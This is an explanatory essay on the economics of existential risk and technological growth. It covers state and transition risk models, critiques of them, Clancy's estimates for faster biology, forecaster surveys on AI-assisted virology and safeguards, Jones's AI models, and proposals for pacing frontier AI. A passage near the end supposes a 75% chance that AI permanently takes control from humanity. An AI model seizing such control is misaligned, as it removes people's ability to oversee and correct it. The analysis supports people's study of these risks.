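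### Spending less time in danger

Nuclear arsenals could destroy a civilization in any year, even one without new inventions. Researchers call this state risk because it builds up for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology.

To add it up, let δ be the hazard rate per year. Cumulative risk, X, is the hazard rate summed over all future time, and the probability of surviving forever is

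$$S = e^{-X}, \quad \text{where} \quad X = \int_0^\infty \delta_t \, dt$$

Survival is possible only if X, the hazard rate summed over all time, is finite, so the hazard rate has to fall toward zero fairly quickly. If it stayed at 0.1% a year forever, catastrophe would eventually be certain.

In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. This covers protective inventions such as vaccines as well as dangerous ones. Because technology passes through each level once, the same total can be worked out level by level instead of year by year:

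$$X = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}} \, dA$$

Here Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances at level A. Dividing by this speed accounts for the time spent at each level, so a society that moves faster through a dangerous stretch faces less risk there.

Suppose that a stretch of technological development has a hazard rate of 0.2% a year and takes 100 years to cross. Cumulative risk is 0.2, and the chance of a catastrophe on the way is about 18%. If people cross the same stretch in 50 years, cumulative risk is 0.1 and the chance falls to 9.5%. If they stop for good halfway, the 0.2% annual hazard continues indefinitely, and the chance of a catastrophe reaches 63% after 500 years and keeps rising.

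People living through the faster crossing might think it was making them less safe, because the hazard rate would rise sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider the opposite case, a shock that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might drop a long way, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the dirty phase of industrialization again. If such shocks happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in disaster.

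If advanced technology never becomes safe, X is infinite and humanity is doomed however fast technology advances. But the speed can still affect how long humanity survives, and it might last much longer if it stopped early at a fairly safe level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this, and in slides from January 2025 they note that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology.

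Among people worried about extinction, those who care most about the distant future have the least reason to want technology to stand still, which reverses the usual association between long-term thinking and caution. Suppose the current hazard rate is 1% a century, and advancing to a permanently safe level of technology would carry a 30% chance of extinction. Someone who looks only 700 years ahead would rather stay at the current level, since that carries a risk of about 7%. Someone who cares about the next million years should want to advance, because a society that stays at the current level for that long is almost certain to die out.

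The argument also assumes that technology never makes up the lost time. If technology falls behind for ten years and then catches up completely, people spend a decade at a lower level of technology and then return to the original schedule. While the hazard rate is rising, that makes them safer. Alex Holness-Tofts and a coauthor reviewed Aschenbrenner's early paper in detail, with input from Trammell. One part of that review, *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, found that in the original model, too, a slump followed by a boom lowered the risk, while the reverse order raised it. So the case against a lasting slowdown doesn't automatically apply to a pause that researchers can make up for afterwards.

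### Why a richer society might buy more safety

None of this gives reason to think that advanced technology will become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that if inventions have made the world more dangerous so far, anyone who speeds them up because of the simple model is acting on "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. They therefore add to the model a government, or "planner", that can give up some consumption to reduce the danger.

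The most that society could consume is A, its level of technology, and it actually consumes a share x of that. The rest goes to safety, either because the planner pays for things like pandemic detection or because it bans profitable but risky products. The hazard rate is

$$\delta = \bar{\delta} A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}$$

where the constant δ̄ sets the overall scale. The exponents are elasticities. If technology advances by 1% and policy stays the same, the hazard rate rises by α percent. If people reduce the share they consume by 1%, it falls by β percent.

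In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard rate, and halving the consumed share cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubles its technology but keeps consuming the same amount therefore halves its hazard rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, which means that putting all new wealth into safety would always make the world safer. If β were not larger than α, humanity could survive only if consumption collapsed, and the pace of growth would make no difference.

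Whether people choose to spend their wealth this way depends on a third number, γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. When γ is 1.5, a typical estimate, doubling someone's consumption makes an additional dollar worth only about 35% as much to them. So as people get richer, giving up a dollar of consumption matters less to them, and they have more to lose in a catastrophe.

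Early on, the planner doesn't think safety is worth paying for, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Later, the planner spends more and more on safety, and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a pattern economists have described in pollution, which tends to worsen as a poor country industrializes and improve once its people can afford to clean up. The curve offers an economic explanation for what Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", in which humanity is able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it.

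Long-term survival is possible in this model only if γ is above 1. Below that, people continue to value extra consumption so much that they never bring the hazard rate close enough to zero. Most macroeconomic estimates of γ are above 1, but they come from how people save, work and take ordinary financial risks, so they may be a poor guide to how governments will respond to the risk of extinction.

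The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. With the example numbers, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today, peaks at just under 0.2% in about 25 years, and then declines. From today onward, humanity's chance of surviving man-made risks is about 65%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose several of the example numbers to produce a clear curve, so the results illustrate how the model works and aren't a forecast. They still give some idea of how much speeding up progress would help. If technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

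Faster growth helps here in two ways. It brings forward the time when people are rich enough to be careful, and it makes them more careful now because a better future is worth more effort to protect. But a general increase in wealth has much the same effect on safety policy as a proportionally similar cut in the planner's discount rate. Persuading governments to care 20% more about the future could improve safety policy roughly as much as making the whole world 20% richer, and would probably be easier, according to the forum review.

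With the example numbers, the consumed share eventually falls by about 1.2% a year, so after a century at that rate people would be sacrificing about 70% of what they could consume. They would still get richer by about 0.8% a year, because technology grows faster than the share shrinks. One can imagine a society like this, with most of its workers monitoring laboratories and computers. But the people in the model accept this sacrifice because they always choose the best policy, and real governments may not.

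### When the danger comes from the step itself

Some inventions are most dangerous at the moment of discovery. If the first nuclear test had ignited the atmosphere, it would have done so in 1945 however long people had waited to try it. This is transition risk, the danger that comes from taking a step to a new technology, and it is the kind Bostrom described with his urn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent it by making the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress as well:

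$$\delta = \bar{\delta} A^{\alpha} \dot{A}^{\zeta} x^{\beta}$$

The new exponent, ζ, measures how steeply yearly risk rises with the speed of progress. Doubling the speed multiplies yearly risk by 2^ζ but halves the number of years needed for the same progress. If policy stays the same, cumulative risk therefore changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1).

When ζ is 1, the two effects cancel out. This is like Russian roulette, where six pulls of the trigger are equally dangerous whether they take a minute or a month. The Stanford economist Charles Jones built this assumption into models he published in 2016 and 2024, including one about AI. Under this assumption, slowing down would not reduce the risk, though stopping before the most dangerous steps would.

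Moving faster increases the risk of catastrophe when ζ is above 1. This could happen if laboratories in a hurry skip checks, or if two new technologies interact in a way nobody has had time to study. Crossing the stretch in the earlier example twice as fast raises the chance of catastrophe from 18% to 33% if ζ is 2, but lowers it to 13% if ζ is one half.

Most real situations probably involve both kinds of risk, and then it is possible to go too slowly or too quickly. The table below gives the chance of catastrophe on a stretch that takes 100 years at the current pace. It compares a world where four-fifths of the cumulative risk at that pace is state risk with one where four-fifths is transition risk, with ζ equal to 2 in both:

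| Pace of all technology | Mostly state risk | Mostly transition risk |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the current pace | 48% | 18% |
| Half | 29% | 15% |
| Current pace | 18% | 18% |
| Double | 15% | 29% |
| Four times | 18% | 48% |

The safest pace is double the current one in the first of the two worlds and half the current one in the second. It is above zero in both, because a society that never completes the transition faces state risk forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about the risk-minimizing growth rate in the newest version of their paper, as quoted in 2PM's *On “Existential Risk and Growth”* (2026): "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive."

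2PM, a business newsletter, concluded that waiting won't end the danger and that we have to outrun it. But the safest growth rate could be positive and still lower than today's. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to estimate how much of the danger comes from existing technology and how much from new steps. We would also need a rough value for ζ, which nobody has measured. If all the danger came from new steps, stopping completely would be safest, as stated in the 2024 paper.

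People who worry mainly about AI may have the second world in mind. Leigh points out that unaligned AI and engineered pandemics make up about three-quarters of the risk in Toby Ord's estimate for this century. The risk that a laboratory loses control of its first superintelligent system is transition risk, because the step itself would be fatal. The risk from engineered pandemics is more mixed, because once a method for making a pathogen is widely known, someone could use it in any year.

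In the 2024 model, policy can also make acceleration safer. Once people have begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration usually lowers cumulative risk for standard values of γ, even when ζ is above 1. Before then, it lowers risk only if ζ is below 1. In the model's simulation, people don't begin giving up consumption for safety for about another 25 years.

The result also assumes that one safety effort can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses works this way, since the same samples could reveal an escape from any laboratory in the city. But each laboratory needs its own sealed cabinets, so running twice as many experiments means buying twice as many cabinets. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula overstates the saving and that they don't consider this part of the paper a thorough study.

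### When safety keeps its own timetable

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result in the simple model requires a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard rate arrives sooner. They also consider the clearest counterexample to their conclusion, in which technology speeds up but safety doesn't.

Suppose that the hazard rate is technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls with the calendar, whatever researchers do:

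$$\delta_t = A_t x_t, \quad A_t = (1+t)^k, \quad x_t = (1+t)^{-2}$$

The exponent k sets how fast technology grows. As long as k is below 1, cumulative risk works out to 1/(1 − k), so the chance of survival falls as technology speeds up:

| k | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (technology stands still) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 or more | Infinite | 0 |

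In this scenario, every acceleration is harmful, and the best plan is to halt technological progress altogether while safety catches up. This makes it a very strong example in favor of general caution.

How closely the real world matches the model depends on what safety consists of. Vaccines and better sensors come from research, so speeding up all research would bring them sooner. Treaties take years to negotiate, and an inspectorate needs time to train staff and earn trust, so a pause in science would not delay either by much. Someone who thinks safety depends mainly on such institutions has a coherent reason to want slower technological progress in general.

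However, a slowdown helps only if the safety factor stays on schedule, and a poorer society might put less money and effort into inspectorates. It may also be possible to speed up the institutions directly, for example by hiring inspectors earlier, without slowing anything else.

### Whether countries would choose safety

The model's planner acts for the whole world. In forum discussions of the early drafts, Carl Shulman objected that this leaves out most of the problem. A world government would have no use for nuclear weapons because it would have nobody to fight. Countries build them because they fear each other, and growing richer doesn't remove the fear. A rich country may accept a risk to all humanity to avoid being conquered, so in Shulman's view rivalry explains more of the danger than poverty does.

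If countries don't fear each other but care only about their own citizens, the hazard rate in the model still rises and then falls, but its peak is higher and comes later. With the example numbers, a planner that counted only a quarter of the harm from a catastrophe would tolerate a hazard rate about three times as high and begin to act decades later. The hazard rate would still eventually fall at the same percentage rate as if the planner had counted all the harm.

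Rivalry is harder to account for, because competitors can also use wealth to race faster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence. Above a certain market size, the companies race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. Giving each company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it can make disaster more or less likely, depending on whether the market is above or below that size. This supports Shulman's objection, since richer competitors aren't necessarily more careful. The model also fits the behavior of AI companies whose leaders ask for a slowdown but say they can't slow down alone.

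Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely concede the point. They write that slowing technology could lower the risk if policy is far from the best available, and they cite work by Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that governments do far too little even by ordinary cost-benefit standards. They reply only that the failure has to be severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. Rivalry between nuclear powers has already lasted more than 75 years, so this condition may well hold. But countries that fear each other would also have trouble agreeing to a general slowdown and keeping to it. A government that slowed down alone would lose influence over how the technology developed.

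### Whether danger will decline

The philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that reducing existential risk is as valuable as many effective altruists believe, criticized the model on different grounds. According to a forum summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he considered Aschenbrenner's curve the best argument that the danger will eventually pass, as it must if humanity is to have a very long future. But in the early version of the model, consumption drove the risk, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. He saw no strong reason in the model to expect those risks to decline if they weren't linked to consumption.

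Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current version is robust to this criticism. Technology now raises the hazard rate directly, and the decline still appears. This answers the objection as Thorstad put it, but the model still assumes that people can buy enough safety by giving up consumption. If someone discovered a cheap weapon with no possible defense, spending on safety might not help.

The forum review concluded that the early paper should move readers toward its contested conclusions "a bit, but not much". Its strongest objection was that α and β, or their equivalents in that version, aren't really fixed. Safety technology might be weak today and powerful in a century, or industries might switch to products that are inherently less dangerous. The hazard rate then depends on which technologies people develop and in what order. Equally reasonable equations can therefore lead to different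 conclusions.

They did consider some results solid, including that richer people have more reason to spend on preserving their future. They also held that believing in a time of perils doesn't require a long list of guesses about particular inventions, since a simple economic model can produce such a period.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since dealt with part of the criticism. Aschenbrenner's original paper had warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grew quickly with the size of the economy and research had rapidly diminishing returns. The 2024 version no longer relies on a growing population to drive progress, and its appendix gives results that don't depend on the exact equations. But these results still compare faster and slower movement along one path of technology, so they wouldn't apply if a slowdown changed the order in which inventions appeared.

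One commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* suggested that existential risk may be low today but become extreme as technology advances, before falling again. In that case, stagnation might be better than growth. This could easily be true over a few centuries. Over an unlimited future, it is false if further growth leads to a safe level of technology and stagnation carries any continuing risk, because that risk would eventually make extinction certain. The commenter also suggested spending a larger share of resources on safety while growth continues, and thought this was mostly what people worried about extinction were already doing.

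### Room for regulation and restraint

In this model, general caution is justified only if transition risk rises steeply with speed, or if safety can't keep up because it depends on slow institutions or competing governments. These conditions are plausible, but each has to be argued for. Arguing that technology has become more dangerous isn't enough, because growth is usually still the better choice in the model even when that is true.

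A temporary slowdown also does only moderate harm. With the example numbers, losing ten years of technological progress lowers the chance of survival by roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage points. A general slowdown of that length could therefore be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival by a couple of percentage points in some other way, but supporters of general caution would have to show how it would do so.

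The model gives no reason to object to specific safety measures. The planner adopts them when it reduces x, and the hazard rate would never fall without them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner insist that their paper isn't an argument against regulating risky technology, since one of the main benefits of growth in the model is that strict regulation arrives sooner. They cite Marc Andreessen's manifesto as an example of writing that seems to reject such regulation, and say that their paper doesn't support this position.

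The results about speed are also compatible with targeted restraint, because they concern all technologies moving together, and a planner who bans a dangerous product is reducing x. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that encouraging vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may well reduce the danger from pandemics more than speeding or slowing all research. This approach is called differential technology development, and their model neither proves nor refutes it.

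Readers have nonetheless used the paper to argue against restraint on AI. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article sympathetic to the progress movement, drew on the paper's findings to suggest that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". The paper doesn't support this. AI is one technology, and much of the danger people see in it comes from the step to more powerful systems. If AI is slowed while medicine and energy research continue, the world can still make progress against other threats. The inference would be stronger if AI came to do most of the world's research, but even then, under the model, the extra years of exposure to other dangers would have to be weighed against whatever safety researchers achieved during the pause.

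In his lecture, Leigh similarly separates the stock of dangerous capabilities from the stock of defenses. He argues that markets pay inventors well for capabilities but poorly for defenses that also protect their rivals and future generations, so an economy can grow quickly while the gap between the two stocks widens. He doesn't think growth itself is the problem, and favors changing the mix of innovation by paying for defenses and regulating the riskiest work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who start from the case for growth, give almost the same advice. They support measures against existential risk that are well targeted and do little to slow broad technological progress.

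## Numerical estimates for faster biology and slower AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner worked out when faster growth would make people safer, but not whether the actual dangers are large enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. A few researchers have tried to settle that by estimating both. Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, did this for biology. He told 80,000 Hours that when he started, he thought the value of faster science was obvious and was frustrated that others didn't take it for granted, but he came to think that taking it for granted was a mistake.

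### Stopping science for a year

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) imagined a philanthropist who pays for better scientific institutions, for example by funding trials of different ways to award research grants. If this works, all of science speeds up, including the biology that might one day let a terrorist design a virus. To judge whether this would be good overall, Clancy compared the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. If stopping would leave people worse off, an extra year of science should leave them better off.

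He counted two benefits, income and health. He assumed that science and technology add about 1% a year to incomes in the richest countries, and that a year without science would eventually cost a quarter of one year's growth, leaving everyone 0.25% poorer from then on. People would also lose a little over half of a normal year's gain in life expectancy. Both losses would come late because discoveries take about 20 years to become useful technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person in the world. In the model, a discovery made now helps that person only around 2100.

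A new pandemic, by contrast, can spread around the world in weeks. Clancy assumed that from about 2038 small groups, or even individuals, will be able to make viruses deadlier than any in nature. In each year after that, any given person has an extra chance, d, of being killed by such a virus. Pausing science for a year makes this dangerous period start a year later and also makes it shorter. This is because he assumed that the period ends only when the world changes so much that past trends stop being a guide, perhaps because of advanced AI, and that this has a 2% chance of happening each year whether or not science pauses. The setup is therefore fairly favorable to delay, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample, where a pause doesn't change when safety arrives.

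He also gave a simplified version. Suppose that a girl is born just as the dangerous period begins and later has a son, and that each would enjoy lifetime welfare U. An extra year of danger costs the girl a fraction d of her welfare. It costs her son the same fraction, since he will never exist if she dies young. Only the son lives late enough to benefit from the extra science, which raises his lifetime welfare by a fraction x through income and y through health. The extra year of science does more good than harm if

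$$2dU < (x + y)U$$

Clancy put x at about 0.125% and y at 0.26%, so the two sides are equal when d is about 0.2%. In his two full models, they are equal at about 0.13% and 0.15%. At about 0.13%, science does more harm than good only if engineered viruses kill, on average, about as many people every year as Covid did in 2021.

### Two groups of forecasters

He based his estimate of the danger on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. About half of the roughly 170 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were experts on particular risks. They argued online and then revised their answers. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* reports that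 the experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%.

On engineered pandemics the two groups differed much more about the worst outcomes than about the milder ones. Most of the figures below are Clancy's calculations from the forecasts, not answers that anyone gave directly:

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
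| Chance by 2100 that an engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10% |
| Extra chance per year that a given person dies this way | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Chance per year that everyone does | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Return on a dollar of science, leaving out extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Value of the future at which pausing science becomes better, in years of the world's present welfare | 19,000 | 95 |

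The return in the fourth row is a multiple of the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It would be 69 without any new danger, so even the experts' forecasts reduce it by less than a third. These returns come from the model with more realistic health assumptions, and the other model gives 326 and 239. If nothing worse than a terrible pandemic can happen, faster science is clearly good on either group's forecasts.

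The risk of extinction changes this because the benefits of one year of science are small compared with the value of the whole future. In the realistic model, those benefits equal about 11 days of present welfare for everyone on Earth, largely because they arrive so late. An extra year of danger with a 1 in 625,000 chance of extinction cancels them if the future is worth about 19,000 years of present welfare. With the experts' forecasts, the future needs to be worth only 95 years.

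The values given for the future in the ethical debate fall on both sides of these thresholds. Someone who accepts Tyler Cowen's guess of 700 more years should keep science going if the superforecasters are right and pause it if the experts are. Someone who expects a billion years should pause it even if the extra year of danger raised the chance of extinction by only about one in 30 billion. Nobody can forecast that precisely, so the model can't settle the question for them.

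Clancy thought that if the superforecasters were right, very few people would value the future highly enough to pause science. Readers of his summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, disagreed. One commenter pointed out that if people settle space and the population grows a thousandfold, a century of that future is worth 100,000 years of the present. He also objected to discounting the future at a steady rate, because by that reasoning people 10,000 years ago should have accepted a slightly better meal in exchange for our civilization never existing. Others replied that people 10,000 years ago couldn't have known how to affect us, and that counting future people this way assumes a total utilitarianism that most philosophers don't share.

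### Why Clancy still favors faster science

He thinks the superforecasters are more likely to be right, and gives three reasons. Participants who were best at predicting what others would answer tended to give lower risks. Among the superforecasters, the best fifth put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4% and the worst fifth at 7%. Participants who worried most about AI also gave much higher odds of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike or a supervolcano, which suggests general pessimism more than special knowledge. When researchers asked experts how likely various groups were to attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022, the middle of the experts' ranges implied nearly three attacks, but there was apparently only one.

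None of this is strong evidence about extinction, because it consists of people's opinions and only 14 of the participants were biosecurity experts. Clancy gave the superforecasters a 75% chance of being closer to the truth than the experts. He thought that if the experts are right, there is an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already happened, in which case stopping science would prevent nothing. If they haven't happened, he saw an even chance that faster science would end the danger sooner by producing better defenses. Multiplying 25% by a half twice gives about a 6% chance that extinction risk makes faster science a mistake.

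He declined to turn this into an expected value because he distrusts models that reach so far beyond experience. The calculation would multiply 6% by the experts' 1 in 4,375, which gives about 1 in 70,000. Weighed against 11 days of benefit, that risk would favor pausing if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. But this leaves out the equally likely case in which faster science shortens the danger, where the gain could be at least as large as the loss. So even someone who accepts all his probabilities can't tell from them whether faster science raises or lowers the chance of extinction.

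He advises speeding up science and reducing the new risks as separate projects, with most of the effort going into speed. He compares this to cutting taxes to help growth while subsidizing renewable energy, and contrasts it with degrowth. He allows exceptions in unusually risky areas, such as gain-of-function research. The advice depends on people being able to reduce the risks separately, which he believes they can do but did not study.

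### What forecasters expect safeguards to achieve

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about two such safeguards in 2025, for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert said 0.3%.

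The experts' median forecast rose to 1.5% when they supposed that AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most had expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025.

To estimate the effect of safeguards, the experts first supposed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, which raised the median forecast to 1.25%. They then supposed that AI companies kept their most advanced models proprietary and made them hard to trick into giving dangerous help, and that the law required companies selling synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The median forecast fell to 0.4%, so the experts expected the safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. Neither measure would stop anyone from doing ordinary biology, but keeping models proprietary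 would restrict the companies and researchers who share them openly.

This is an opinion about safeguards, not a test of them, and it concerns epidemics far smaller than any that could end civilization. A safeguard that stops most amateurs might do little against the few skilled and patient people who could cause the worst outcome.

A later experiment gave forecasters a chance to check themselves. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while the others could also use AI models from the summer of 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the results:

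| | Novices with the internet only | Novices with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Share who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant. After learning this, most forecasters kept or lowered their risk estimates, and the median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues found that the superforecasters did best and the virologists worst, which gives some support to Clancy's preference, though the samples were small.

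So forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test of laboratory skill and overestimated how much it would help novices in the lab. The result may not last, because AI models have improved a lot since 2025. The forecasters said that if a repeat of the experiment found 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without, they would put the risk at 0.7%.

### How much danger faster growth could justify

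Clancy left AI out because private companies drive its progress, not the universities his philanthropist would help. Charles Jones modeled AI in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, using AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. People choose how many years to use it before stopping permanently.

One more year of AI costs 1% of everyone's remaining life and adds 10% to what they consume. It is therefore worth continuing until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones started from evidence that it is now worth about six times. How soon it reaches ten depends on γ, which again measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

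| γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption, compared with today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, so people keep accepting risk until the total chance of extinction reaches one in three. When γ is 2 or more, there is a limit to how much consumption can improve life, and people stop much earlier because they soon have most of what they want. Economists can't say with confidence which value applies to incomes 55 times higher than today's, since nobody has ever had to decide whether to risk extinction for such incomes.

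People would accept a higher risk of extinction from AI if it also lengthened their lives, because they would gain more of what extinction would take away. Suppose that people face a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future by 1% a year, but otherwise value every year of life equally. Their remaining lives are then worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. If AI halves the death rate, their lives are worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. For that gain, they would accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 25%, even if they placed no value on the extra consumption. Jones found that with longer lives of this kind, people with a γ of 2 or 3 would accept a risk of about 25% to 30%. Bostrom's figure of 97% is much higher because he assumed that AI would multiply life expectancy by 35.

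Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compared a wider range of futures, including some in which AI takes over and humanity dies out much later. With what they consider a realistic aversion to risk, a planner acting for humanity would pay a lot to prevent even an unlikely extinction. If the risk can't be reduced to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop the technology at all. They found that this preference could reverse only if extra consumption never stops mattering, as in Jones's case with γ equal to 1. Even then, the planner would pay a great deal for safety.

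Jones put a figure on that spending in 2025, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He began with Covid, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP, through reduced economic activity, to deal with a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of its people. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5% of GDP a year.

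People would pay that much only if it removed the risk completely. How much it makes sense to spend depends on how much risk the money removes, which Jones had to assume. He concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year could be justified, even if future generations count for nothing. According to the figures Benjamin Todd gave Crawford, 1% of world GDP would be about 10,000 times what the world was spending on existential risk in 2021. The world probably couldn't spend that much well at first, because few people are trained to do the research.

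### Four ways to pace AI

These models treat the risk from AI as something people accept or pay to reduce. They give no indication of what a slower pace would achieve. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, addressed that in August 2026. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four rules that the US government could impose on its leading AI companies, mostly by controlling how they use their computing power:

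| Rule | Example | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | They could store up data for later training |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when it is less useful |
| Older models for AI research | Companies may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
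| Risk limit | Each company may cause no more than a 1% existential risk per month | The estimates are subjective, and companies will try to influence them |

The second rule requires companies to publish their safety research because a regulator can't easily distinguish it from research that makes AI more powerful. If a company used the reserved computing power to improve its models, its competitors would get the results too. The group would begin with the simplest rule and work toward the risk limit, which it considers the best rule if governments can implement it well. It admits that even this limit is "enormously high". By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

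To illustrate the risk limit, the group supposed that AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. It assumed a 75% chance that AI permanently takes control from humanity if those months pass at full speed. With the risk limit in force, the chance might fall to about 40%. The group estimated that the United States could delay for about a year before China caught up. It gave the numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed and the danger.

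### Gan's ceiling and deadline

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) built a model around those numbers. Gan noticed that under proposals like these, a government promises both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to meet a deadline, so that AI does not fall so far behind schedule that a rival overtakes it. Whether the government can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

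In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research. The hazard rate in any month is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

where F is the capability of its best model and Ḟ is how fast that is rising. The first term is state risk from running the current model, and the second is transition risk from advancing to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Gan assumes that the total transition risk is the same at any speed, so a delay usually has to increase S to make the world safer.

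Gan's ceiling is a hazard rate of about 4.9% a month for the whole industry, or 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. At the productivity he assumed, each halving takes 2.9 months if the laboratory does nothing else, so the research takes at least 17.2 months. Full-speed development takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumed (17.2 divided by 30), no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

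Under the policy he studied most closely, the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety research for a year, and its models get no more capable. Then it develops AI along the original path, a year late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so by then it has four times as much, and development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half. The laboratory uses the rest for more safety research.

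Both promises hold under this policy as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that minimum, which Gan calls the productivity bound, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and the loss comes early because they get nothing for the first 30 months. If a government could be sure that research was as productive as assumed, a milder policy would also leave a risk of 8%, and customers would lose only 4.1%.

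If the research produces no protection at all, the minimum shares raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, and a rule making companies do their research with models 21 months old raises it by 17 points. A one-year pause at the very start still lowers it by about 5 points, because the early models are fairly safe to run while everyone waits and the laboratory later has enough computing power to pass through the dangerous stages faster. This assumes that rushing doesn't make each step more dangerous. A pause that begins after about month 13 increases the risk.

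A ceiling on the hazard rate also limits total risk less than it seems to. A hazard rate of 4.9% a month for 30 months would give a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than the chance at full speed. The actual risk under the safety-first policy is much lower only because the hazard rate stays far below the ceiling until near the end.

Gan says the numbers in his scenario are judgments, not estimates. The most important one, the productivity of safety research, is also the least direct. He inferred it from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could lower the risk from 75% to 40%, treating the regulation as a one-year pause. The fall to 8% therefore depends mostly on two numbers that the group offered as an example. He notes that other forecasters give much lower risks, including surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5% to 10%. By his equations, if the risk at full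 speed were 10%, the same policy would lower it to about 0.6%.

The policy also depends on early safety research still applying to much stronger models. If half of that knowledge goes out of date, the policy can no longer keep both promises, even at the productivity he assumed. Amodei's comparison of earlier models to bacteria is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Gan found that if early knowledge fades and stronger models also make safety research three times as productive, the best time for a one-year pause is about nine months into development. Waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%.

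### What the estimates imply for each response

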